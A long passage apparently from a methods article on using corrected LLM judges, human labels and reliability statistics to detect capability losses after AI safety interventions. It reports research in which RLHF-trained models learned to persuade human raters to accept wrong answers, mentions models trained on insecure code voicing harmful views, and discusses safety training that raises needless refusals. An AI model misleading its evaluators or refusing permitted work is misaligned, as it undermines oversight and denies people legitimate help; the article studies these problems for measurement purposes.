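Smaller changes in meaning are harder for judges to detect. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, edited scientific claims and asked seven judges whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording. Others changed the correct verdict, for example by turning a method that "may improve performance in this basin" into one that improves it in all basins. Human annotators decided which way these edits should move the verdict. With the threshold set so that judges kept the same verdict for about 94.5% of the wording-only edits, they changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They missed increases in a claim's confidence more often than increases in its scope.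 The task is narrow, but it is relevant here because safety training tends to change how much a model hedges.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) reports a similar weakness with factual errors. As the researchers added more errors to a set of answers, LLM-judge scores tracked the number of errors less closely than more explicit fact-checking methods did.

One remedy is to tell the judge to put accuracy first. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tried this with GPT-4.1 as the judge on 500 Arena-Hard prompts, keeping both models' answers fixed. The total score moved by 0.49 points out of 100, well within the margin of error. The winner changed or became a tie on 26.9% of prompts, but much of that also happened when Yorke reran the judge with the same instructions. The two models may have been about equally accurate, or the judge may have been unable to follow the instruction well. Without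 known errors in the answers, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Other results are more favourable to judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models, partly by having them mark 600 answers as accurate or inaccurate. Changing the prompt or the judge rarely affected how often the marks were correct, and they call judges "broadly trustworthy in aggregate". However, leniency varied by up to 56.1 percentage points between judge models, so a before-and-after comparison needs the same judge and prompt throughout. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested how much meaningless padding affects a judge. The measured bias was 0.547 in a very small model and about 0.13 in a much stronger one.

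The evidence on whether judges prefer longer answers is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of 21 judges, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), that found almost no such preference, while three of Soumik's five judges clearly had one. The audit's other main finding is that the usual check, how often a judge agrees exactly with a label, overstates how well judges tell answers apart.

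Newer judges therefore no longer show some of the old biases, but the findings on formatting and small changes in meaning support Feuer and colleagues' main point. Most of these experiments used edited answers or isolated preferences, so they show what a judge can miss but don't measure how often a safety intervention causes such problems.

### What checkable tests miss

A test can detect a loss only in the abilities it covers. Multiple-choice accuracy barely reflected the damage to the compressed Llama-2-70B, and no answer key can show whether a model's condolence letters have become colder.

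Tests with checkable answers are especially likely to miss new refusals, because exam questions rarely sound dangerous. In the circuit-breaker experiment, Llama-3's measured refusals nearly tripled while its average on checkable tests barely changed. An LLM judge is better at detecting new refusals if the prompts include requests the model now refuses, because it usually gives a refusal the lowest score.

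SOS-Bench includes XSTest and SGXSTest, which test for exaggerated caution, but they make up only 550 of its 129,090 safety items. Many of the other items reward refusal. Wrong answers also count as safe on WMDP, a component that tests hazardous knowledge, so a model that has lost some scientific knowledge scores as safer. To measure needless refusals, a developer would have to report XSTest and SGXSTest separately.

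Checkable answers also don't guarantee that a test measures what its name suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks using results from 53 models. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, fit better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. BBQ supplies 45% of SOS-Bench's safety items, so a fall in that safety score could partly be a loss of reasoning.

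Tests can also be saturated. If the questions are far too easy for a model, it can lose some ability and still score 99%. The SafeChain results fit this pattern, with a smaller drop on MATH500, where s1.1-32B started at 91.6%, than on the harder AIME24 and GPQA, though the AIME24 drop rests on three problems. Contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, can have the same effect, because a model may remember the answer to a problem it can no longer solve.

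Scores also depend on test settings such as the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. Feuer and colleagues ran one fine-tuned Mistral-7B model with different templates, and its LiveBench average was 14.1 with one and 3.8 with another. Using the same template before and after an intervention helps, but fine-tuning can change which template suits the model, so a drop in score may disappear when the developer corrects the template.

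These limits are good reasons to keep some measure of open-ended answers, though that measure need not be an uncorrected judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues asked LLM judges and crowdworkers to pick out the poor answers among long texts. The task was difficult for both, and the crowdworkers did worse overall than the LLM judges.

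## The case for judges corrected with human labels

Careful human raters are too slow and expensive to cover every answer. On the third view, the judge therefore rates every answer and people rate a random sample. The sample shows how far off the judge is, so the judge doesn't need to be unbiased. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies this idea to ranking systems and contrasts it with the more common effort to build better judges through prompting, fine-tuning or debate.

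### Prediction-powered inference

The main method is prediction-powered inference (PPI). Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many machine-learning predictions but few reliable measurements. For a simple average, it amounts to a technique survey statisticians already used.

To apply it to a safety intervention, a developer has both versions of the model answer the same items. On each item, the judge's difference is its score for the new version minus its score for the old one. The developer averages these differences over a large number of items, N. People then rate both answers to a random sample of n further items, ideally without knowing which version wrote which, and the judge rates those answers too. The average gap between the human and judge differences on the labelled items is the correction:

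corrected difference = mean judge difference on N items + mean (human difference − judge difference) on n labelled items

If the judge flatters the new version by 0.1 points, the first term is 0.1 too high and the second is, on average, 0.1 too low, so the bias cancels out. This works for any judge, however poor, as long as the labelled items are a random sample of the same kind of item. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise, though. With SD for standard deviation, the variance is:

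variance = (SD of judge differences)² / N + (SD of gaps)² / n

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate.

Suppose the judge's scores show a mean difference of −0.02 on 2,000 items, which looks like no loss. On 100 labelled items, the mean difference is −0.15 in the human labels and −0.03 in the judge's scores. The mean gap, human minus judge, is −0.12, so the corrected difference is −0.14. If the judge's differences have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the gaps have one of 1.2, the variance of the corrected difference is 0.0005 + 0.0144 = 0.0149, and the interval is about ±0.24, or −0.38 to 0.10. The estimated loss is seven times the judge's original figure, but the data are still compatible with no loss.

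Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled items. An unlimited supply of judged items would narrow the interval only from ±0.239 to ±0.235. The developer would need about 313 labelled items for the interval around the same estimate to exclude zero.

The judge may even have made things worse. If the human differences also have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 100 human labels alone give −0.15 ± 0.235, a slightly narrower interval than the corrected one. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight, *w*:

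tuned difference = mean human difference + *w* × (judge's mean on the N items − judge's mean on the labelled items)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. In this example the best weight is about 0.48, which gives an estimate of −0.145 ± 0.215. The interval is about 9% narrower than with the human labels alone, but it still includes zero.

### High agreement and false findings

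Many researchers show that the judge agrees with people on a small sample, then run statistical tests on the raw judge scores instead of correcting them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) argues that this is never justified and offers evalstats, an open-source Python package that applies the correction.

Arawjo simulated comparisons between two equally good conditions, with varying amounts of bias and noise in the judge. Any significant difference was therefore a false positive, which should happen 5% of the time at the usual threshold. On average, a paired t-test on raw judge scores produced false positives in 15.4% of runs, and the corrected test in 5.3%. With real judges the figures were 78.8% and 5.3%, though the first comes from a deliberately harsh set-up in which a different judge scored each condition. The corrected test also detected a fairly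 small real difference 47.7% of the time, compared with 23.2% for the human labels alone.

Raw scores still produced too many false positives when agreement was high. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when two standard measures of agreement were about 0.80–0.90, a range researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". The false-positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99.

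A judge that agrees better with people can also produce false differences more often. Noise lowers a judge's agreement with people, but it also widens the margin of error, so a small bias is less likely to be mistaken for a real difference. For example, a judge might favour one version by 0.1 points on a test of 400 items. If its differences have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 0.1, and the test reports a false difference about 17% of the time. A more consistent judge with the same bias and a standard deviation of 0.5 would agree better with people, but its standard error is 0.025, and the test reports a false difference about 98% of the time. Agreement has to be nearly perfect to rule out the bias.

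The simulation results were more intuitive for right-or-wrong marks, with fewer false positives as agreement rose. But the false-positive rate could still be about 37% even when Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81.

Arawjo also produced a false finding with real data. Six LLM judges from six providers scored 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English, and Arawjo averaged their scores. Trained raters had given the four topics almost the same average score. On 120 of the essays, 30 per topic, the judges' agreement with the raters was 0.66, which counts as "substantial". Yet a test on the raw judge scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), while the raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning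 0.06 points too low. After the judge scores were corrected with the raters' labels for the 120 essays, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

Two versions of a model may differ less than two essay topics do in the features that sway a judge. Still, a bias of 0.15 points is larger than the loss of 0.1 in the earlier example.

A second demonstration uses synthetic data to show how a judge's bias can hide a real change. A feedback tool improves by 1.5 points out of 25 when told to write plainly, but its answers get shorter, and the judge gives longer answers higher scores. On 60 items, the difference in judge scores was −0.08. With 15 labelled items, the corrected difference was 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The correction reversed the verdict in about 63% of 60 random draws. Arawjo chose a bias that almost exactly cancelled the gain, so the example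 doesn't show how common such cases are. The same bias could hide a loss of accuracy if a safety intervention also made answers longer.

### How much the judge adds

The benefit of a corrected judge depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the human ones. Arawjo gives a formula for the effective sample size, the number of human labels that would be equally informative without a judge:

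effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² (1 − n/T))

Here T is the total number of items, labelled and unlabelled. In the worked example ρ is 0.42 and ρ² is 0.17, so the 100 labels are worth about 120. The judge's ratings on 2,000 more items therefore save the developer from labelling about 20.

Arawjo suggests from the simulations that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, where it increases the effective number of labels by about half, and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. These are rules of thumb, and the gain can be modest even at 0.4. With 30 of 300 items labelled, a ρ² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of 17 labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition, and evalstats reports no corrected results with fewer than 15.

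When both versions answer the same items, ρ must be the correlation between the human and judge *differences* in score between versions. The correlation between raw scores can be very misleading. If people and the judge both give high scores to answers about easy questions and low scores to answers about hard ones, their scores will correlate strongly even if the judge never detects which version answered better. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives the variance for such paired designs and points out that the correlation of differences can be higher or lower than that of the raw scores.

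*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), which compared successive versions of AI agents, reported a lower correlation. Its main dataset had 35 coding agents that each tried to fix the same 250 software issues. Three judges saw each issue and the proposed fix, and decided whether the fix worked. The reference was whether it passed the project's tests. Across 20 pairs of old and new versions, the typical correlation between judge and tests was 0.31 for single results but only 0.21 for differences between versions. For differences, ρ² is therefore about 0.04, far below Arawjo's lower threshold.

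Li then simulated what a developer would learn from 80 labelled issues. The 95% interval was 14.9 percentage points wide with the test results alone, 19.8 with ordinary PPI and 14.2 with PPI++, so adding the judges' scores narrowed it by 5% at best. The scores helped more on a set of expert-labelled web tasks, where PPI++ narrowed the interval by 13%. The correlation on those tasks was 0.62 for single results and 0.46 for differences.

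Differences are harder to predict because two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If the judge is equally accurate for both versions, and their results and the judge's errors are equally variable, Li shows that:

gain for differences = gain for single scores × (1 − r) / (1 − r_e)

The gain is the proportional increase in effective labels. The correlation between the two versions' true results is r, and r_e is the correlation between the judge's errors on them. Among the coding agents, r was about 0.6. A mild safety intervention changes few answers, so r might be 0.9. If r_e were 0.5, the judge would provide only a fifth of the gain it gives for single scores. But two versions of one model often write nearly the same answer, so the judge may make the same mistake on both. If r_e were also 0.9, the gain would be the same as for single scores. A developer can find out which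 case applies only by labelling some pairs of answers.

Even when the correction saves few labels, it makes the stated uncertainty more accurate. The judges' 95% intervals contained the difference measured by the tests in only 80% of Li's comparisons of coding agents. With 80 labelled issues, the PPI++ intervals contained it 94.1% of the time.

### Fresh labels for each comparison

Human labels would cost much less if developers could collect them once and reuse them for every later version. When a judge marks answers right or wrong, a common approach is to estimate its error rates on human-labelled answers and use them to correct the success rate it reports. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a correction that uses a labelled calibration set, and reports that it can give better estimates than human labels alone if the judge is accurate enough. But reusing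 these error rates for a later version is safe only if they stay the same.

Li tested this with the coding agents, using a standard formula:

corrected success rate = (judged success rate − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

The false acceptance rate is the share of failed fixes that the judge accepts, and the true acceptance rate is the share of working fixes it accepts. When these rates came from the old version, the correction made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases and raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

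Much of the error comes from dividing by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for working and failed fixes. One judge, GPT-5 mini, typically accepted about 87% of working fixes and 66% of failed ones, a difference of 0.21. If the new version's style raises both rates by 3 percentage points, dividing by 0.21 turns that increase into an error of about 14 points. A developer therefore needs new human labels on the answers of each version being compared.

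Those labels must also come from a random sample. Labelling only suspicious answers would give a poor estimate of the judge's error on the rest. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at its mistakes on the labelled items, because the judge would then look more accurate on them than it is on other items.

Random samples can mislead when losses are rare. Suppose one correct answer in 40 becomes wrong and the judge misses all of these errors. A random sample of 100 items contains 2.5 of them on average, but about 8% of samples contain none and another 20% contain just one. A developer with one of these samples would see little reason to correct the judge. The interval would probably also be too narrow, because its width depends on how much the gaps between human and judge scores vary within the sample. If people and the judge agree on every labelled item, the method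 treats the judge as perfect. For this case, Arawjo suggests adding two artificial items to each condition, one where the judge's score is too high by the smallest possible amount and one where it is too low by the same amount.

### What human raters miss

The obvious objection to human labels is their cost, especially when only experts can judge the answers. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate how models handle executive decisions, points out that another group of raters would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes harder as the researchers lose access to the original experts. In a before-and-after comparison, the same people should therefore rate both versions at about the same time, because a change of raters could look like a change in the model.

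Disagreement between raters is manageable if it is random, because it widens the interval without shifting the estimate. On 84 of the web tasks that Li used, two experts agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

Errors that most raters miss are more serious. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes how people evaluating model answers tended to skim or look for keywords. Fluent, well-organised answers encouraged them to fill in gaps and accept speculation as reasonable, and they had trouble noticing contradictions. Human raters can therefore share the bias toward fluent prose that their labels are supposed to correct in the judge.

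Training can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had a few minutes, for example three to ten, to decide whether an answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering test and by 18.3% on a programming test. The models are now old, but developers still train models on human preferences, and a safety intervention that does so could make errors both more common and harder to spot.

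PPI cannot remove a bias in the human labels, because it treats them as the truth. If new errors cause a true loss of 0.1 and the raters notice only half of them, more labels will narrow the confidence interval around an estimated loss of 0.05.

Developers can avoid some of this by giving raters more time, reference answers and access to sources. They can also mix in answers with known errors and count how many the raters catch, which would at least show whether the raters could have missed a loss of this kind.

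### Checkable answers as labels

PPI needs trustworthy labels, which can come from a person or a program. Li used software tests. Test results don't depend on how persuasive an answer is, and they usually take little time or computation to get. When that is true, a developer can test every answer and doesn't need a judge. A corrected judge is useful on these tasks only when each test takes a lot of time or computation, such as running a large program for hours.

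A judge's bias measured on maths problems with answer keys can't be relied on to correct its scores on open-ended requests, such as letters and medical explanations. The correction requires the labelled items to be a random sample of the items under study, and judges' errors can differ a great deal between tasks. On the web tasks, Li found that judges accepted a failed attempt more often if other agents had solved the same task. With the coding agents, the judges instead accepted failed fixes much less often when most other agents had solved the issue.

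Developers can still reduce the number of human labels by using programs to mark the maths and coding items and a corrected judge for the rest. Programs can also check parts of many open-ended answers, such as whether they keep to a word limit or quote accurately. Raters can then concentrate on whether the answer is clear, complete and suited to the person who asked.

Tests can be wrong too. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review a sample of fixes using the project's own solution as a reference. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the test result for 23.4% of the fixes that failed the tests but that most judges had accepted, and for 49.1% of those that passed but that most judges had rejected. When the judges and tests all agreed, it disagreed with the result for only 2.9%. GPT-5.5 may share the judges' biases, so these figures don't show that the tests were wrong that often. But they suggest that when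 a judge and a test disagree, a person should look at the answer before relying on the test result.

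## Whether repeated scores agree, and what agreement shows

Running a judge again on the same answers shows whether its scores are consistent, without the expense of human labels. If the scores vary between runs, a single round is weak evidence. A judge with consistent scores may still miss a small capability loss, since even a judge that gave every answer an 8 would be perfectly consistent.

### The intraclass correlation

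The usual measure of repeatability for scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Researchers have the judge score a set of answers several times, then split the variance of the scores into two parts:

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance between repeated scores of the same answer)

If the variance between answers is 4 and the variance from the judge's inconsistency is 1, the ICC is 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in single scores comes from differences between answers. Only some versions of the ICC also count it as error when one run is stricter overall than another.

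Two studies from 2026 reached very different figures for agreement between repeated scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models score two answers to each of 29 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, and repeated this 50 times. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied how training a model to write insecure code can make it express harmful views on unrelated subjects. The study used a judge to rate how well aligned each answer was on a scale of 0 to 10. To check their judge, the researchers had it score 100 answers three times.

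| Judge | Temperature | Scores per answer | Answers | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 50 | 58, with average scores of 9.3–9.4 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.0 | 50 | the same 58 | 0.774 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 3 | 100, about a third each with low, middle and high scores | 0.977 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of the answers the same score all three times. The two studies used different models, temperatures and answers, so we can't tell exactly how much each contributed to the gap. The choice of model clearly matters, because the two OpenAI judges differed a good deal on the same answers at the same temperature.

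### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At 0 it always takes the most likely word, and at 1.0 it samples according to its probabilities. Yagubyan tested temperature 0 only on choices between two answers, not on scores. At temperature 1.0, GPT-4o-mini's verdict differed from its most frequent one in 13.3% of runs, and GPT-4.1-mini's did in 13.9%. At temperature 0, these rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining differences to variation in how the provider runs the model. The order of the two answers also varied between runs, so a preference for one position may also contribute.

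A lower temperature makes a judge more repeatable but not necessarily more sensitive. Suppose that at temperature 1.0 a judge gives an answer an 8 with probability 60% and a 9 with probability 40%, an average of 8.4. After a safety intervention the answer is slightly worse, and the probabilities become 80% and 20%, an average of 8.2. At temperature 0 the judge gives both answers an 8 every time, so its scores miss the decline. The mean over many items may still fall, because the most likely score will drop on other items. But the runs agree perfectly on this item because the judge always gives its most likely score, so their agreement doesn't show that its judgment is more precise.

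### The spread of the answers

The choice of answers alone could explain most of the gap between the ICCs. Yagubyan chose pairs of strong answers, which left little variation between them. Schreiber and Goldstein balanced their sample across the scale, which made the variance between answers large.

If the judge's random error stays the same and only the spread of the answers changes, a standard formula predicts the new reliability. Zimmerman and Zumbo (2015), in *Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power*, give it as:

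new reliability = 1 − (old variance of scores / new variance of scores) × (1 − old reliability)

Suppose the scores in the balanced sample had a standard deviation of 3 points, which is plausible for scores split in this way. In Yagubyan's study, the scores for one set of answers had a standard deviation of 0.9, and those for the other had 0.6. Claude Haiku 4.5's ICC would fall from 0.977 on the balanced sample to 1 − (9 / 0.81) × 0.023, or 0.74, on the first set and to 0.43 on the second. A judge may be more consistent about answers that are all clearly good, so the real drop could be smaller. Still, the same judge at the same temperature could have an almost perfect ICC on one set of answers and a poor one on another.

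This also affects how to read Yagubyan's conclusion that the scores contain almost as much noise as signal. With the two judges pooled, 44.7% of the variance in scores was within questions. The error share was lower for each judge alone, at 42% and 23%, so the pooled figure probably includes some disagreement between the judges. More importantly, the noise was only about 0.6 points, which would make up about 4% of the variance on answers whose scores had a standard deviation of 3.

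An error of 0.6 points gives a single score a 95% margin of about ±1.2 points, so a 9 for one answer and an 8 for another is weak evidence that the first is better. The error matters much less for a mean over hundreds of items, provided the errors are random.

### Repeating the same mistake

A judge that scores consistently can still disagree with another judge. When Schreiber and Goldstein had GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 score the same 100 answers, Krippendorff's alpha between the two judges was only 0.627, and their scores differed by 2.27 points on average. GPT-4.1-mini gave a 0 or a 10 to 81% of the answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 39%.

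The two judges also gave different estimates of the gap between models trained on insecure code, which wrote 51 of the 100 answers, and models trained on secure code, which wrote the other 49. Claude Haiku 4.5's mean scores for the two groups differed by 1.04 points, and GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.54. With about 50 answers per group and such large disagreements on individual answers, this discrepancy could be due to chance. But rerunning Claude Haiku 4.5 would have produced almost the same 1.04 each time, which could easily give a false impression of precision.

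Norman and colleagues also found in their audit that a highly repeatable judge can be biased and inaccurate. At temperature 0, repeatability across 16 of their judges averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder set of comparisons with objectively correct answers. The small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias, with choices that departed by 19 percentage points from an even split between the two positions. On JudgeBench it picked the correct answer only 64.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50% for guessing.

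Scoring one answer at a time avoids position bias, but a consistent judge will still repeat its other biases. If it favors a tone that the intervention makes more common, running it 50 times will measure the distorted score more precisely without correcting it.

### When error-free scores look unreliable

Some reliability statistics don't even require a second run. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, comes from educational testing and applies to checklists with yes-or-no items. It measures whether answers that satisfy one item on the list tend to satisfy the others:

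KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of total scores)

K is the number of checklist items, and p is the share of answers that satisfy a given item. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of p(1 − p), and KR-20 is zero.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how little KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, can reveal about a judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and Zhu chose which of them each answer would contain, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which claims were present, and 180 of its outputs were usable. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have had nearly the same mediocre KR-20, so 0.52 should not be read as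 the judge's reliability.

The match was partly luck. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of its verdicts, and independent errors at that rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But the errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which made the checklist items look more closely related and raised KR-20 again. With only 13 questions left in the analysis, the data were compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.07 in either direction.

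The simulations are stronger evidence. Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in completeness. When every answer had the same chance of containing each claim, KR-20 was 0.01. When some answers contained about a tenth of the claims and others about nine tenths, it was 0.68. A judge with twice the error rate of another could also get almost the same KR-20 if the answers it scored varied more in completeness.

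Zhu's data also include the judge's acceptance rates, which are much more useful for measuring a loss than the KR-20 of 0.52. The judge accepted 99.9% of the claims that were present and 10.4% of those that were absent. If a safety intervention made a model leave out one claim per answer, the judge's total would fall by 0.999 − 0.104, or about 0.9. The judge would therefore register about 90% of the loss, which is a good result, as long as its error rates were the same for both versions of the model.

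However, the judge was less accurate than average on some checklist items, and five of the 130 accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. If the intervention removed those claims, the judge would probably miss much more of the loss. The task was also easier than most real judging, because Zhu built the answers from fixed sentences that the judge only had to recognize.

### The 0.7 threshold

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tried to separate the judge's behaviour from the quality of the answers. They used a graded response model, a statistical model for ordered ratings in which each answer has an underlying quality, θ:

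chance of scoring at least k = logistic(α × (θ − β_k))

The threshold β_k is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or higher. The discrimination α is how sharply the chance of such a score rises with quality. Choi and colleagues ran seven judges with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. In the model, each version has its own α and thresholds, but an answer's quality is the same across versions.

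They set two requirements for a consistent judge. Changing the prompt should have little effect on how widely quality varies among answers with the same score. The judge should also have a marginal reliability of at least 0.7, which they define as:

marginal reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average squared uncertainty)

Marginal reliability for helpfulness on the HelpSteer-2 dataset ranged from 0.64 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four of the seven judges reached 0.7, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o met both requirements. According to Choi and colleagues, a low value suggests a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

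Zhu objects that marginal reliability also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. The graded response model separates the judge's thresholds from the quality of the answers, but the final ratio combines them again. If all the answers are about equally good, the ratio's numerator is small, and even a good judge's reliability can fall below 0.7.

Choi and colleagues' results support this objection. All seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when they could only mark yes or no for whether replies in a conversation were understandable. Most of them scored above 0.7 on the other qualities of the same replies. GPT-4o's reliability on naturalness was 0.57 with a three-point scale and 0.95 with a five-point scale, and a change in its fundamental capability is unlikely to explain that difference.

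The comparison between judges is more useful than the threshold. All seven judges rated the same answers, so differences in the material can't explain the gap between 0.64 and 0.86. But the more reliable judge may not be more accurate. Marginal reliability was highest, at 0.80–0.96, when the judges rated generated images, yet those scores had almost no correlation with human ratings.

### The reliability of a difference

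A developer who wants to measure a capability cost needs the difference between two scores on each item, and that difference is usually less reliable than either score. Suppose the scores of the old and new versions each have a reliability of 0.90 across the items of a test, and the correlation between them is 0.85. If the scores of each version have a variance of 1, then 0.90 of it is true variation and 0.10 is error. With independent errors, the calculation is:

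variance of the differences = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.85 = 0.30

error variance of the differences = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20

reliability of the differences = (0.30 − 0.20) / 0.30 = 0.33

In general, the reliability of the difference between two scores is (r − c) / (1 − c), where r is the reliability of each score and c is the correlation between them. Subtracting the scores removes most of the true variation, because the two versions share it, but leaves the errors of both scores.

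A reliability of 0.33 makes it hard to tell which items got worse. If one item's score fell by three points more than the average, the best estimate is that the answer's quality fell by only one point more than the average. A developer who reads the ten answers with the largest drops will therefore see many whose scores fell largely by chance.

Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, argue that this textbook calculation is too pessimistic. The calculation assumes that both sets of scores have the same spread and reliability, and that their errors are independent. Unequal spread can make the differences much more reliable, but a mild safety intervention probably doesn't change the spread much. Correlated errors are more likely to help, because mistakes the judge makes on both versions partly cancel out. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the reliability in the example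 would be 0.67 instead of 0.33.

### Overall and Woodward's paradox

A test can detect an average loss even when reliability is low. In *Unreliability of difference scores*, Overall and Woodward (1975) showed that a significance test can be most powerful when the reliability of the differences is zero, although many researchers in psychology had concluded that difference scores were too unreliable to measure change.

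If an intervention lowers the true score of every answer by exactly 0.1 points, the true differences are all the same, so their variance is zero. Any variation in the measured differences is then error, and their reliability is zero. But the judge's error is the only thing obscuring the loss, and it averages out over many items.

If the true losses vary between items, reliability goes up, but so does the total variance, which makes the mean loss harder to detect. With n items:

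reliability of the differences = variance of true changes / (variance of true changes + error variance)

standard error of the mean loss = √((variance of true changes + error variance) / n)

Reliability depends on the ratio of true-score variance to error variance, while the power of a significance test depends on their sum. Zimmerman and Zumbo illustrate this with two made-up sets of scores that have the same total variance. The sets have reliabilities of 0.096 and 0.904, but the test is equally powerful for both.

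For example, a safety intervention could lower the true mean score on 1,000 items by 0.1 points in two different ways. It could make every answer worse by 0.1 points, or it could turn one answer in 75 into a refusal that loses 7.5 points and leave the others unchanged. In both cases, each score has an independent error of 0.6 points, as in Yagubyan's study.

| Cause of the loss | Variance of true changes | Error variance | Reliability of differences | Chance of detecting the loss |
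|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer slightly worse | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | about 96% |
| One refusal in 75 answers | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.51 | about 75% |

The differences are much more reliable in the second case, but the test is less likely to detect the loss. The higher reliability does make the refusals easy to find among the individual answers.

Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter on reliability helps explain why the two results don't conflict. It divides the variation in benchmark scores into differences between models, differences between items, interactions between the two, and noise. A uniform loss is a difference between models, whereas the reliability of difference scores concerns only the interactions, meaning whether some items changed more than others. A developer can't separate these interactions from noise with a single score per answer, and so has to score the answers more than once to learn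 which items changed.

Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, objected that the statistical model behind the paradox rarely fits psychological data. It wouldn't fit most safety interventions exactly either, since they seldom affect every answer equally. But Overall and Woodward (1976), in *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance*, had already pointed out that zero reliability is the extreme case of a continuous relationship. The refusal example also has the same pattern, even though its loss isn't uniform.

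The critics were right that careful measurement still matters, and Overall's *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve* agrees. Random error in the original scores weakens the correlation between them, and a paired comparison relies on that correlation to cancel out differences in item difficulty. If the judge's error in the first case were 1.2 points instead of 0.6, the chance of detecting the loss would fall from 96% to about 46%. The reliability of the differences would be zero at both error levels, so it would not show that the test had become much weaker.

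### Statistics that bear on a mean loss

The most useful figure for detecting a mean loss is the standard error of the mean difference, in points on the judge's scale. It reflects both the judge's random error and the variation in how much each item changed. The standard deviation of repeated scores for the same answer shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the judge, and so whether judging each answer several times would help.

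A developer can check the random error by scoring all of the old version's answers twice and comparing the two means. With an error of 0.6 points per rating and 160 ratings, as in MT-Bench, the means would typically differ by about 0.07 even if nothing had changed. A loss of 0.1 would be hard to distinguish from that difference. If the means differ by far more than the random error predicts, something has changed between the runs, such as the provider's version of the judge.

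Having the judge score answers of known quality can reveal a mistake that it makes every time, which the standard error and repeated scoring do not. It can also show how much of a real loss the judge detects, as the acceptance rates did in Zhu's study.

The ICC, KR-20 and marginal reliability can't show whether a judge would detect a mean loss. A value may be low only because the answers were similar in quality, and it can be high even when a bias hides the whole loss. The ICC and marginal reliability are better suited to comparing how consistently several judges score the same answers. The reliability of the differences is better suited to deciding whether it is worth looking for which items got worse.

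## Scores crowded at the top or bottom of the scale

How much of a real loss a ceiling effect hides depends mainly on how many answers already earn the top mark.

### How a cap hides a loss

Imagine the score a judge would give each answer if the scale had no top, and call it the latent score. On a scale that stops at 10, the judge gives the latent score if it is below 10, and a 10 otherwise. If an intervention slightly lowers every latent score, answers below the cap lose the full amount, while answers well above it lose nothing. So, for a small loss:

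fall in mean score ≈ latent loss × share of answers below the cap

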